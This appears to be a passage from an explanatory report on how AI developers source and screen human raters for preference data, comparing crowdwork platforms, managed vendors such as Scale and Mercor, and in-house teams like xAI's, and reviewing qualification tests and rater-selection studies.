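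The difference affects training. NVIDIA excluded comparisons whose ratings averaged out to zero from its reward models' training data, so a vendor whose raters hedge loses more of its labels at that stage. A client that uses the strength of each preference would also train its reward model to separate responses more sharply in English than in Korean, even if Korean speakers' preferences were just as strong.

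### When a competitor buys into the vendor

Vendors learn from the specification how a developer wants its assistant to behave, and from the prompts what the developer is working on. They may also see responses from models that nobody outside the company has used. About 86% of the responses that raters scored for HelpSteer2 came from three generations of NVIDIA's internal models.

In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing it at about $29 billion, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's own AI. This created a problem for Scale's other clients. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports concerns that the deal could give Meta more insight into what its rivals were building. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, another large client, planned to leave.

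Within days of the Meta deal, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, but the deal may only have hastened an exit that was already under way. A spokesperson said Scale supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI had decided over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Forbes had already reported that OpenAI was winding the work down. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said just after the deal that the company intended to keep working with Scale. One person familiar with the matter told Metz that OpenAI had increasingly turned to other suppliers, including Mercor, a newer company that had started out using AI to recruit tech workers.

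Choosing a vendor that no competitor owns removes only part of the risk, because the vendor may still work for several rival labs at once. A client can also split its work so that no single supplier sees all of it. OpenAI has used several suppliers, which by April 2026 included Handshake AI, a data-labeling company that supplies specialists for a project described below.

OpenAI also uses outside contractors for the ChatGPT review program that Cox described in September 2026. They pick tasks from a dashboard, and under their written guides, responses should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". OpenAI removes usernames from the prompts and filters out personal information, but the filter misses some. Reviewers sometimes also see a summary of the user's past requests to ChatGPT, which can include where the user lives. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging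 that "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Splitting a program like this among several companies would keep the client from depending on one, but it would give more companies access to private conversations. Each company might also train its raters to label slightly differently, as seems to have happened with NVIDIA's two vendors, even though they worked from largely the same guidelines.

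### From generalists to credentialed experts

Scale began with many contractors doing simple labeling of text and images, and gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. Newer vendors such as Mercor focus on finding experts. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, either directly or through vendors such as Scale and Surge AI.

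Much of the work that managed vendors do is no longer preference labeling. In April 2026, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* described Project Stagecraft, in which Handshake AI supplied OpenAI with 3,000 to 4,000 specialists in fields from soil science to commercial flying. They wrote realistic work assignments for ChatGPT and earned at least $50 an hour. Handshake reviewed each submission twice, and OpenAI reviewed it a third time. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Handshake also asked contractors for documents, spreadsheets and code from their past jobs. Real work is better evidence of skill than a line on a résumé, but it may contain a former employer's secrets, which OpenAI told contractors to remove before uploading.

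A client that asks for raters with a degree or a license is mainly paying for people who can spot mistakes. This skill has become more important as models have improved. In the first HelpSteer dataset, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores was 0.85. In the second, it was 0.94, while the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. Nearly every response now reads well, so good responses usually differ from bad ones in correctness. The figures probably overstate how much correctness matters, since the same rater gave both scores and may have scored a response higher on everything because it made a good impression.

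Raters' expertise also determines which prompts a client can have labeled. NVIDIA removed prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because the raters couldn't judge them. For HelpSteer3, it hired people with software experience and collected 8,857 code comparisons.

But a degree shows only that someone once learned a subject, not that they are careful, up to date or good at guessing what a user wants. A pharmacist would know that the reassuring answer about ibuprofen was wrong, but if both answers were correct and differed only in length and warmth, there would be no special reason to trust the pharmacist's preference over another rater's. The credential also helps only if the vendor has verified it and the person who earned it is doing the work, since vendors' projects attract impostors and spammers too.

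There is little direct evidence that experts label preferences better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* mainly argues that specialists must add something because the labs with the strongest language models still pay for them, but this shows only that those labs believe specialists help. Rater agreement offers little evidence either, since after the same filtering it was 0.894 for science questions, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions. In a small test for the first HelpSteer, 12 volunteers with at least an undergraduate education in computing or a related field ranked three models' responses to 80 questions. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.383, so their similar backgrounds did not lead them to judge responses the same way.

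A fair test of experts against generalists would give both groups the same comparisons, some containing known errors. NVIDIA's specialists and generalists worked on different questions, so its results can't show what the same money would have bought if spent on more generalists. If three experts each spend 15 minutes on every comparison and earn $50 an hour, a dataset the size of HelpSteer3 would cost about $1.5 million in wages, plus the vendor's fee and the cost of labels the client discards.

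## Employing raters in-house, and choosing among the three sources

A developer that wants pharmacists to judge its model's medical answers can ask a vendor to find them or hire them itself. Hiring them gives the developer control over the tests, the instructions and who sees the model. The developer must also handle recruiting and payroll, take on legal risk, and keep paying raters in weeks when there is little to label. In-house raters can also be contractors. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, hires both employees and contractors and supervises them itself.

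### Researchers as raters

The smallest in-house team is the research group itself. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out to train a model whose summaries of Reddit posts were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters through Upwork and two labeling services because they had too little time to make the comparisons themselves. Their published dataset has 64,832 comparisons, which would take one person about a year of full-time work at two minutes each.

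Researchers who rate even a few hundred pairs soon learn where their instructions are unclear. In OpenAI's 2019 project with Scale, the researchers labeled a sample only after raters had already rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences. Labeling a sample earlier would probably have exposed the problem.

But researchers disagree among themselves too. Stiennon and colleagues, the source of the 73% agreement rate among OpenAI researchers mentioned earlier, found that their trained raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers also know which result they hope for, which makes them poor judges of their own model.

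Some organizations give the labeling to other staff. The raters for *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle ride-hailing requests, were employees and full-time interns whose jobs included labeling. They did it during normal working hours, so the project had no hourly rate to report. The organization still pays for the labels through salaries, which are the same whether the raters make 50 comparisons in a month or 5,000.

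### What direct employment changes

When a vendor recruits the raters, it usually decides who passes. An employer writes and marks the tests itself, so it sees every wrong answer. A client can get some of this control over a vendor's raters by testing them itself. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project on language quality, used a vendor's raters for 47 language varieties and hired one expert directly for each of 43 languages. The vendor checked its raters' identity, location and fluency and gave them its own quizzes. Meta's researchers then gave both groups practice tests that the researchers had already answered themselves. Anyone who scored below 80% had further training.

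The two groups differed more in how much attention they got. The experts had two or three live question sessions a week with the project team, and the vendor's raters had one. Meta also used the experts' answers as gold labels for finding mistakes in the vendor's work, so a few dozen direct hires could check a much larger group. Most languages had only one expert, though, so if that person misread a guideline, vendor raters who had understood it would look wrong.

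Regular contact with raters matters because judging well takes effort and the company cannot directly observe the quality of their work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as a moral-hazard problem. A supervisor who talks to raters every day at least hears their questions and reasons. Questions from a vendor's raters tend to reach researchers secondhand. In the project behind *Safe RLHF* (2023), the vendor's quality staff collected them and took them to the researchers in frequent, sometimes daily, meetings.

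Contact can also teach raters which answers the researchers want. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of language models as judges, the researchers wrote the guidelines and questions but had no contact with the 46 contractors who answered the questions. A separate team recruited the contractors, paid them $35 an hour and checked their work. That team could exclude someone only for reasons unrelated to the measures under study, such as failed attention checks. It excluded one person, and putting that person's 14 reviews back moved the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. This separation suits an evaluation, because the researchers have a stake in the result, but it would be a handicap in collecting training labels, where the goal is often to pass on the researchers' standard.

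An employer can also keep confidential prompts and unreleased responses on its own systems, where only its own staff see them. A developer that builds its own labeling software keeps some of that control when it uses outside raters, because they can rate responses without the developer handing the files to a vendor. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere describes using both internal and external raters for multilingual data, in labeling software it built.

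### xAI's "AI tutors"

xAI's raters, whom the company calls AI tutors, are the best-documented in-house team. In September 2025 they were the company's largest group, with about 1,500 people. Most of what is public about the cuts that month comes from Business Insider, whose reporting other outlets summarized.

Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that managers first met raters one-on-one about their projects and asked some of them to highlight colleagues' contributions. Then, on a Thursday night, the team's new leader, Diego Pasini, reportedly told staff to pause their work and complete tests by Friday morning on subjects including science, coding, finance, medicine and safety. One test covered Grok's "personality and model behaviour", and another was for "shitposters and doomscrollers", meaning people fluent in internet provocation. Some tests ran on CodeSignal,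 a site for assessing programmers, and others on Google Forms.

That evening, September 12, xAI emailed at least 500 people to say it was cutting generalist raters. It ended their access to company systems immediately and promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30. The company announced the same day that it would expand its specialist team "by 10x".

It is unclear how much the test results affected how xAI sorted its workers. Outlook Business reports that more than 200 people acknowledged the instruction with a check-mark emoji and over 100 replied with questions and concerns. According to Gazetteer SF's *Specialize or die*, workers submitted their tests by Friday morning, which left xAI less than a day to mark them. The company may also have relied on the earlier meetings or on workers' job categories. Neither article gives a pass mark.

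An employer can also owe raters pay after their work ends. Paying all 500 through November 30 would have cost xAI about $7.7 million, with no labels in return, if they all worked full time at $35 an hour, the bottom of the range xAI advertised a year later. A developer using Prolific can stop posting tasks and owe nothing further.

Employment law applies to the tests as well. The labor lawyer Shannon Liss-Riordan told Gazetteer SF that even neutral-looking layoff criteria can support a discrimination claim if they fall more heavily on a protected group, such as women or employees of color. She had received no such case from xAI's former staff and would not guess whether the tests had that effect. But a company that scores employees on their feel for a certain kind of online humor may also be selecting by age or sex.

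xAI's move toward specialists has been uneven. In March, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reported that the company was advertising for traders, portfolio managers and credit analysts. By June it had paused specialist hiring. *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026) relays Bloomberg's explanation that applicants had overwhelmed the human resources department and that the pause was meant to be temporary. Two managers of specialist training had also left. Within days, *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported a new opening.

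The same week, xAI replaced Pasini with an engineer from Starlink, the satellite-internet business of SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes a team that included "hundreds of experts", which is hard to reconcile with tenfold growth unless the company started with very few specialists.

xAI was hiring again by September. xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026), a posting for humanities specialists, offers $35 to $75 an hour in the US for full-time, part-time or contract work. Eligible US staff get health insurance, a retirement plan and paid sick leave. The successful applicants will evaluate Grok's answers, write model responses and work with engineers on tests and scoring criteria, so preference labeling is at most part of the job. The company says it cannot currently hire in Illinois or Wyoming, without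 giving a reason. It accepts remote raters from anywhere in the world, subject to legal eligibility, and some may use their own computers. An in-house rater comparing unreleased responses on a home laptop is not obviously a smaller security risk than a vendor's rater doing the same.

An in-house team also needs managers. SpaceXSI's *Manager, Human Data Operations*, a job posting under the merged company's newer name, lists a salary of $108,000 to $162,000. The manager oversees several team leads, writes labeling guidelines, builds certification programs, and tracks how often work is sent back and how much of the raters' time is used. A client of Scale pays for similar supervision through the vendor's fee, and only while it is buying labels.

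xAI remains unusual. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) contrasts it with rivals that typically rely on contractors from outside firms.

### The three sources side by side

The table describes the usual pattern, but a developer that keeps a regular group of Upwork raters for a year, as Anthropic came close to doing early on, gets some of the benefits in the right-hand column.

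| | Crowdwork platform | Managed vendor | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who screens | The client, using platform filters and its own tests | The vendor, following the client's requirements | The developer |
| How well the client knows each rater | By an account and its past work | Often by an anonymous number | By name, background and daily work |
| Speed of scaling | Fast for general raters, slow for rare skills | Fast, including for many specialists | Slow, limited by recruiting |
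| Confidentiality | Weak | Protected by contract, but the vendor may serve rivals | Strongest, if raters use company systems |
| Ease of replacing a rater | Very easy | Easy, though the vendor may choose the replacement | Hard, with notice, pay and retraining |
| Exposure to fraud | High | Moderate, and hard for the client to see | Lowest, but real for remote hires |

### What practitioners weigh

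Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in late 2025, nine of whom had managed raters as well as rated data themselves. All ten called the choice of rater population a key decision, and it was by far the biggest one in managing raters. They chose among human experts, crowdworkers, AI models and mixtures of these, considering whether the task needed expertise and whether it needed a human point of view. Seven saw experts as the gold standard but said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. Two said that AI models made fewer errors than people but that those errors were harder to explain.

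Budget therefore seems to outweigh expertise quite often in this group. The group had only ten members, all based in North America, and five worked on legal projects while only two worked on general-purpose machine learning. They were also choosing what kind of rater to use, not who should employ the raters. None of them gave confidentiality as a reason, though a team with an unreleased model would probably rank it near the top.

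### Two contrasting choices

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 general chat comparisons in two weeks, with three raters on each. That is 30,000 labels, or 2,500 hours at five minutes a label. Two weeks is too short to build an in-house team from nothing, but a developer that already has one can use it. In 2025, xAI's 1,500 raters could have done the work in under two hours each.

Teams that don't employ raters in-house need a large group of outside raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that MultiPref, a public preference dataset, came from 189 Prolific raters who averaged 225 labels each. At that rate, 30,000 labels would take about 133 raters, each working about 19 hours over the two weeks. At the $14 an hour that MTurk workers wanted in the survey described earlier, they would earn $35,000 in total before fees. The vendor in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025)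 set rates from $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country, so the same work would cost $70,000 at its lowest rate.

A developer with a vendor contract and a tested specification might well pay the vendor's higher price to avoid screening 133 strangers. A developer without a contract should use Prolific, because negotiating one could take much of the two weeks. That developer's researchers would need to spend the first few days rating a sample themselves and running a small paid trial.

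Expertise matters little to the choice of source. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, concludes that pooled labels from non-experts can be highly reliable on general tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Choosing between two chat responses depends more on taste, and pooling will not remove a preference for long answers that most of the crowd shares.

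Suppose a developer needs six months of medical comparisons on a model it has not announced. Secrecy rules out an open platform, where anyone who passes the filters can photograph the screen. It is also a reason to avoid a vendor that works for rival labs, though the developer could pay a vendor to find and vet candidates, then supervise them itself on its own systems. Six months of work is long enough to justify recruiting and training raters in-house.

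Eight part-time clinicians working 20 hours a week would supply 4,160 hours over 26 weeks. If a careful medical comparison takes 15 minutes, they could produce about 16,600 labels, enough for three clinicians to judge each of roughly 5,500 comparisons. At $90 an hour, their wages would be about $374,000. The developer should start recruiting well before it needs the labels, because applications can pile up, as xAI's did. Its own researchers can test the guidelines in the meantime.

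If one of the eight clinicians leaves, the team loses an eighth of its capacity and what that person learned from months of discussing disputed cases. *Counting on Consensus* also warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree with one another while amplifying the same biases. For example, eight hospital doctors comparing two accurate responses about ibuprofen might all prefer the one in clinical language that a worried patient could not follow. The developer should therefore include a pharmacist and a nurse on the team. It should also ask lay raters which accurate answers they can understand, using responses from a model that is already public.

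## Qualification tests and trial tasks

After finding candidates, a developer has to decide whose labels to use. Many programs use several qualification tests and trial tasks in a row, because a careful reader may still judge responses badly, and a person with the right degree may not read the instructions.

### Meta's tests for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of open language models, describes the company's tests in unusual detail. Candidates took four tests.

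| Test | What candidates did | What they needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section to reach the other two, then an average score of 4 on those |
| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two that required a written answer | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 on the written ones |
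| Judging answers | 31 questions that involved grading an answer to a prompt or ranking several answers | The same choice as Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing answers | Responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

Meta's staff graded the written work by hand. For the test on judging answers, team members first answered the questions themselves, so the score measured how closely candidates agreed with Meta's researchers.

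It is unclear whether Llama 2's preference raters took these tests. Meta used human raters both to write example answers and to compare responses for its reward models, and it describes the tests only as a way to choose people for "our different data collection tasks". Chalkidis links the tests to the answer writers and considers it unknown whether preference raters took them. The ranking questions suggest that they did, since someone hired only to write answers would have little need to rank them. Meta did not publish the number of raters, so outsiders can't tell how selective the tests were.

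### What each kind of test can detect

Reading tests screen out people who would misunderstand a prompt or response, a problem that good judgment can't make up for. Writing tests matter mainly when the job includes writing. Meta's raters wrote their own prompts and Anthropic's early raters held whole conversations with the model, so both companies had some reason to care how well their raters wrote.

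A comprehension quiz on the instructions catches people who skipped them or misread a rule. For example, NVIDIA's third dataset required raters to flag requests for medical advice instead of judging them, and one quiz question would reveal who had missed that. A quiz shows less about how someone will judge two responses that break different rules.

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction to ignore the task and pick the second option. *PlaylistEval* (2026) had MTurk workers compare pairs of answers to questions about long videos, made 10% of the items trivial, and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed the check. Such checks catch random clickers and simple bots, but an attentive rater with poor judgment will pass them.

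Gold-labeled comparisons are much closer to the job, and most candidates may fail a demanding set. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) recruited Prolific users who had at least an undergraduate education and reported strong language skills, then had them rate 20 examples that experts had already rated. Of the 787 people who tried, 167 (21%) passed. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, candidates had to rate and rank 100 gold-labeled samples.

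Written justifications can reveal that a rater chose the right answer for a bad reason. If Scale's raters had needed to explain their choices in 2019, OpenAI might have learned sooner that some of them were rewarding copied sentences. In the project behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, raters completed ten multi-turn training tasks and explained their choice at every turn. In the real work, they explained 28% of their choices. The project removed more than 350 raters who failed several checks, for reasons including repeated low-quality explanations, pasted text and suspected use of AI to write the explanations. Someone has to read the explanations, though, and a fluent writer can make a careless choice sound considered.

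Paid trial batches show how fast someone works and whether they want to continue the work. They can also closely resemble the real job. For example, PLLuM's candidates corrected flawed responses and held live conversations of 4 to 10 turns with different models, choosing the better continuation as they went.

Credential checks assess a candidate's background rather than their work. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle everyday value dilemmas, required candidates to have a master's degree and verified their academic backgrounds. Candidates also had to score 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test and reach a kappa above 0.75 with the gold labels on 50 samples.

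Education may not predict good labels on general tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text labeling, education, political knowledge, and news habits did not reliably predict how well crowdworkers agreed with human reference labels. The analysis covered only about 20 workers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### The "Needle in a Haystack" study

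In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recorded how many people each stage of a screening process removed. They wanted MTurk workers who could score article summaries, which requires much the same reading and judgment as comparing responses. All 200 candidates were in the US and had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The qualification task began with training on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether everything in the summary also appeared in the article. Candidates restated the instructions in their own words and then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own expert ratings. The last summary came with an attention check, which 62 people failed. Another 112 passed the check but made more than one mistake. The remaining 26, 13% of the original group, made at most one mistake.

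These 26 could then take an endurance task made up of ten tasks of about five minutes each. In each, they read four summaries and scored from 1 to 10 how well each summary captured the article's main points. Nineteen people accepted and 12 finished, leaving 6% of the original 200.

The endurance stage removed people who declined or gave up, but it removed no one for bad ratings. Zhang and colleagues later found from the timing data that one of the 12 raters who passed had submitted most of the tasks in less time than an average reader would need to finish the articles. That rater also agreed with the others much less often.

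The researchers then invited all 12 remaining workers to rate how well summaries matched a reference summary, and eight completed the work within a week. The researchers also gave the task to other groups and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for any number of raters.

| Group | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Eight workers who survived the screening | 0.534 |
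| Eight workers recruited through CloudResearch | 0.513 |
| 276 other MTurk workers | 0.080 |
| The same 276 after a statistical filter that kept 19% of them | 0.380 |

The third group met the same platform requirements as the original 200 but took no test, and its agreement was barely better than chance. Screening workers in advance was also cheaper than paying everyone and using a statistical filter to discard bad ratings afterwards. One full set of ratings on the task's 30 items cost $27 from the screened workers, or about $91 including screening, compared with $175 using the filter.

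Zhang and colleagues also compared the workers with experts. On the endurance task, the best-matched pair of workers reached a kappa of 0.55, while three outside researchers reached only 0.27. This comparison is biased toward the workers, because the 12 workers form 66 pairs and the three researchers form only three, so the workers had many more chances to produce a high score.

The evidence that the surviving workers were right is much weaker. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and the experts' was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The margin of error ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the sample could not distinguish fairly strong agreement from fairly strong disagreement. CloudResearch's workers did about as badly, at 0.08, while GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83. The screening found people who agreed with one another, but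 matching the experts on three summaries did not guarantee that a worker would match them later. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a check on correctness.

### Teaching during the test

A candidate who fails a test may not have learned the task yet. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *Cicero*, where they recruited MTurk workers to debate difficult labeling questions in pairs. One task was to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The official rules were intricate, counting a national official as living in her country but not a city official as living in her city. In early trials, many workers rushed through the training and argued without understanding the rules.

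The researchers tried filtering workers only by their performance on gold questions, which failed because it did not teach workers the rules. They also tried keeping the workers whose written justifications were most complex, as measured by a formula that estimates the school grade needed to read a text. This helped little and made the pool much smaller.

They replaced these filters with gating, in which workers read about one concept, immediately answered a question about it and got feedback before moving on. Workers had to pass a final quiz before starting work. Anyone who scored below the threshold repeated the training and retook the quiz with its questions in a new order, and the researchers dismissed those who used up their attempts. For the task about where people had lived, the quiz had six questions and workers got two attempts. They then had to get three further gold questions all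 correct.

The evidence for gating comes from Chen and colleagues' experience over several pilots, not from a controlled comparison with gold questions alone. They found that, after gating, workers' initial accuracy had no significant correlation with the complexity of their writing. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's conjecture that raters who write well also judge well, since the study had few workers and its questions, unlike many preference comparisons, had right answers.

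### Interviews conducted by AI

Mercor, a vendor that recruits specialists for AI labs, screens applicants with an automated interviewer. Its help page for applicants, *AI interview*, calls this the "standard and only method for screening candidates", although some roles also require written forms or sample tasks. Applicants cannot choose to speak to a person instead.

The interview takes about 20 minutes and is in English unless the role requires another language. Candidates turn on a camera and microphone, and some also have to share their whole screen. The software asks questions about the role, transcribes the answers and evaluates them. Candidates can practice as often as they like and retake the real interview up to three times, but hiring managers can see how many retakes they used.

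Applicants to Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing, which pays $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions and evaluation materials, have a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and then complete a brief paid assessment. Three minutes is enough to find out whether someone can explain themselves, but probably not to measure much research skill.

A Verge and New York Magazine story, published in Chinese translation by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. When a Mercor page first asked her to turn on her camera and talk to an interviewer named Melvin, she thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab. Some weeks later, she did the interview because she needed the money. Melvin, a male voice with no face, asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, she received an offer that required a background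 check and monitoring software on her computer. On a later project, she rated chatbot conversations with real users.

The published evidence that AI interviews work comes from other companies and other jobs. One of the closest studies, *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), reports two randomized experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform with an AI interviewer much like Mercor's. Two of the researchers were affiliated with micro1.

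In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four engineering jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw only the résumé and its automatic score, while others also saw the interview report. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had picked them. The managers passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The second experiment, in a live hiring process, found a gap of 20 points, but it had only 70 finalists and the gap could be due to chance.

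The interviews caught overstated skills that a résumé check alone would have missed. In the second experiment, about 21% of candidates who completed an interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had shown a skill.

However, Aka and colleagues had no data on how well anyone did the job. An AI interview might predict success in a human interview partly because some people are good at interviews. The AI interview report improved predictions more than twice as much for junior candidates as for more experienced ones, and vendors like Mercor increasingly want experienced specialists.

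Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, measured what happened after hiring. They randomly assigned applicants to an AI or human interviewer, and human recruiters made the decision in both cases. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. But all 48 postings were for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). Talking to strangers is a large part of that work, so an interview is practically a sample of the job, whereas preference raters read quietly and choose. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring tools, warns that a fluent conversation can reward a communication style unrelated to performance.

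A vendor could test whether interview scores predict label quality by admitting some candidates regardless of their scores, then comparing those scores with the quality of the labels they produce.

### How tests go wrong

Many of Mercor's assessments count toward several job listings, which spares candidates from repeating tests but makes leaked answers more valuable. Mercor bans sharing answers, reposting questions and using AI tools without permission. It also disables copy and paste in some assessments, usually allows only one attempt and doesn't give out scores. These precautions don't show that anyone has leaked answers.

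Candidates can also coach one another without breaking any rules. Mozibox's *My AI Interview Experience for Mercor's Medical Role* (2025), one applicant's blog post, advises others to read up on language models and prepare an example of how their specialty could use one, with evaluation metrics. A doctor who follows this advice may well score higher without knowing any more medicine. Researchers' tests are vulnerable too, since all 787 candidates for *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* rated the same 20 examples. To limit this, a developer can draw questions at random from a larger set and hide new gold items in the paid work that follows.

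Meta's language test took 50 minutes. If candidates spent two minutes on each of the 73 questions in the next two tests and 15 minutes on each of six written answers, the whole process took nearly five hours. The paper doesn't mention whether Meta paid for that time.

Long tests drive applicants away, and may drive away the ones a project most wants to keep. In both micro1 experiments, about three-quarters of applicants never completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Aka and colleagues found little sign that the dropouts would have done worse in it. Applicants who completed the interview, including those who failed, were more likely than the dropouts to have a new job five months later, which suggests that they were looking harder for work. Aka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Avery and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for US tech jobs. Requiring a recorded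 interview that an AI would evaluate cut the share who continued by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants the most.

Paying candidates for the qualification test should make them more likely to accept further work. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers paid all 230 candidates an average of £9.58 an hour, whether or not they passed. They invited 50 to do the main task, and 45 accepted. Zhang and colleagues paid about $2 an hour for their qualification task, and 19 of 26 accepted the next stage. The studies used different tasks and paid differently afterwards, so test pay may explain only part of the difference in acceptance rates.

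Fair pay makes screening more expensive, because most of the money goes to people who fail. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find 12 workers, or about $43 each. Paying $14 an hour for the qualification task, the rate MTurk workers wanted in Huang and colleagues' survey, would have raised that to about $183, or 13 hours of wages for each person kept. That cost is easier to justify if the person stays for months than if the project lasts two weeks.

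A language test can exclude people who judge answers well. Meta's candidates had to score 90% on the first section of the language test, apparently the one on grammar, before Meta assessed how they judged answers. A pharmacist whose first language is Tagalog might spot the dangerous ibuprofen answer and still fail over misplaced articles. Mercor's English interviews carry a similar risk for roles that involve mostly reading. A developer hiring people to compare responses can start by testing them on comparisons, and test their writing only if the job requires it.

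**Easy gold items.** Researchers prefer test questions with indisputable answers, which excludes hard cases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took four test questions from items on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their gating questions "simple and unambiguous". In their second task, a word-association puzzle with 7 to 10 possible answers, workers who had passed the gate answered only 66.7% of the real questions correctly on their own. After discussing the questions in pairs, they answered 98.8% correctly, so many of them could do much better than they first did.

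Meta's pass mark suggests the same problem. Raters had to match the team on more than 26 of 31 questions, or at least 87%, while OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summary comparisons. If Meta's questions had been as hard as those comparisons, most of its own researchers would probably have failed the test.

A better set of gold items would include comparisons that are hard to judge but possible to check, such as the ibuprofen pair, where the more polished answer is wrong. Candidates who judge by polish will fail that item, but those who click at random still have an even chance of getting it right, so the test needs a fair number of such pairs. These pairs take time to write, and they don't help choose raters for comparisons where both responses are accurate and differ only in tone.

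## Screening raters for agreement with researchers

When researchers write the answer key for a qualification test, the test selects raters who agree with them. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters this way. Ouyang and colleagues published the criteria and cutoffs, and also studied a second group of raters who never took the test.

### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI's earlier raters had compared summaries and story continuations, but InstructGPT's raters would judge responses to whatever customers had typed into OpenAI's website, including violent, sexual and political requests. OpenAI therefore wanted people who would notice harmful material and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. It assessed candidates from Upwork and Scale AI on four criteria.

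| Criterion | What candidates did | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive speech | Marked which prompts and responses in a prepared set could provoke strong negative feelings | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Ranking responses | Ranked several model responses to customers' prompts by overall quality | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Writing responses | Answered sensitive prompts that called for a nuanced reply | An average of 6 out of 7 from the researchers |
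| Self-assessment | Named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | None |

OpenAI could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it added a self-assessment that asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize. This helped it build a team that collectively covered many groups. The answers had no objective score, so the researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymized data. The cutoffs were soft, and a candidate who scored 73% on ranking could still be hired. OpenAI hired about 40 raters, keeping the team small so that the researchers could stay in close contact with the raters, who worked full time.

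Only the ranking test closely resembled preference labeling. The other three criteria dealt with sensitive content, which the raters later found in about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model. The 75% cutoff for flagging may also have been easy to reach. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish the share of test items that were sensitive, but if it was a quarter, a candidate who flagged nothing would have scored 75%.

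### The mismatch that led to screening

The practice grew out of OpenAI's 2019 project with Scale AI, in which raters favored summaries that copied whole sentences. To measure how far the raters' choices differed from their own, Ziegler and colleagues had two researchers label a sample of 100 items that five raters had each labeled. Each item offered four responses, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

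| Who is compared | Happy story continuations | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the researchers' agreement with the raters, but the appendix lists those numbers as the raters' agreement with one another, so the main text probably reports the wrong row. Either way, the researchers matched the raters on fewer than half of the items and matched one another on about 60%.

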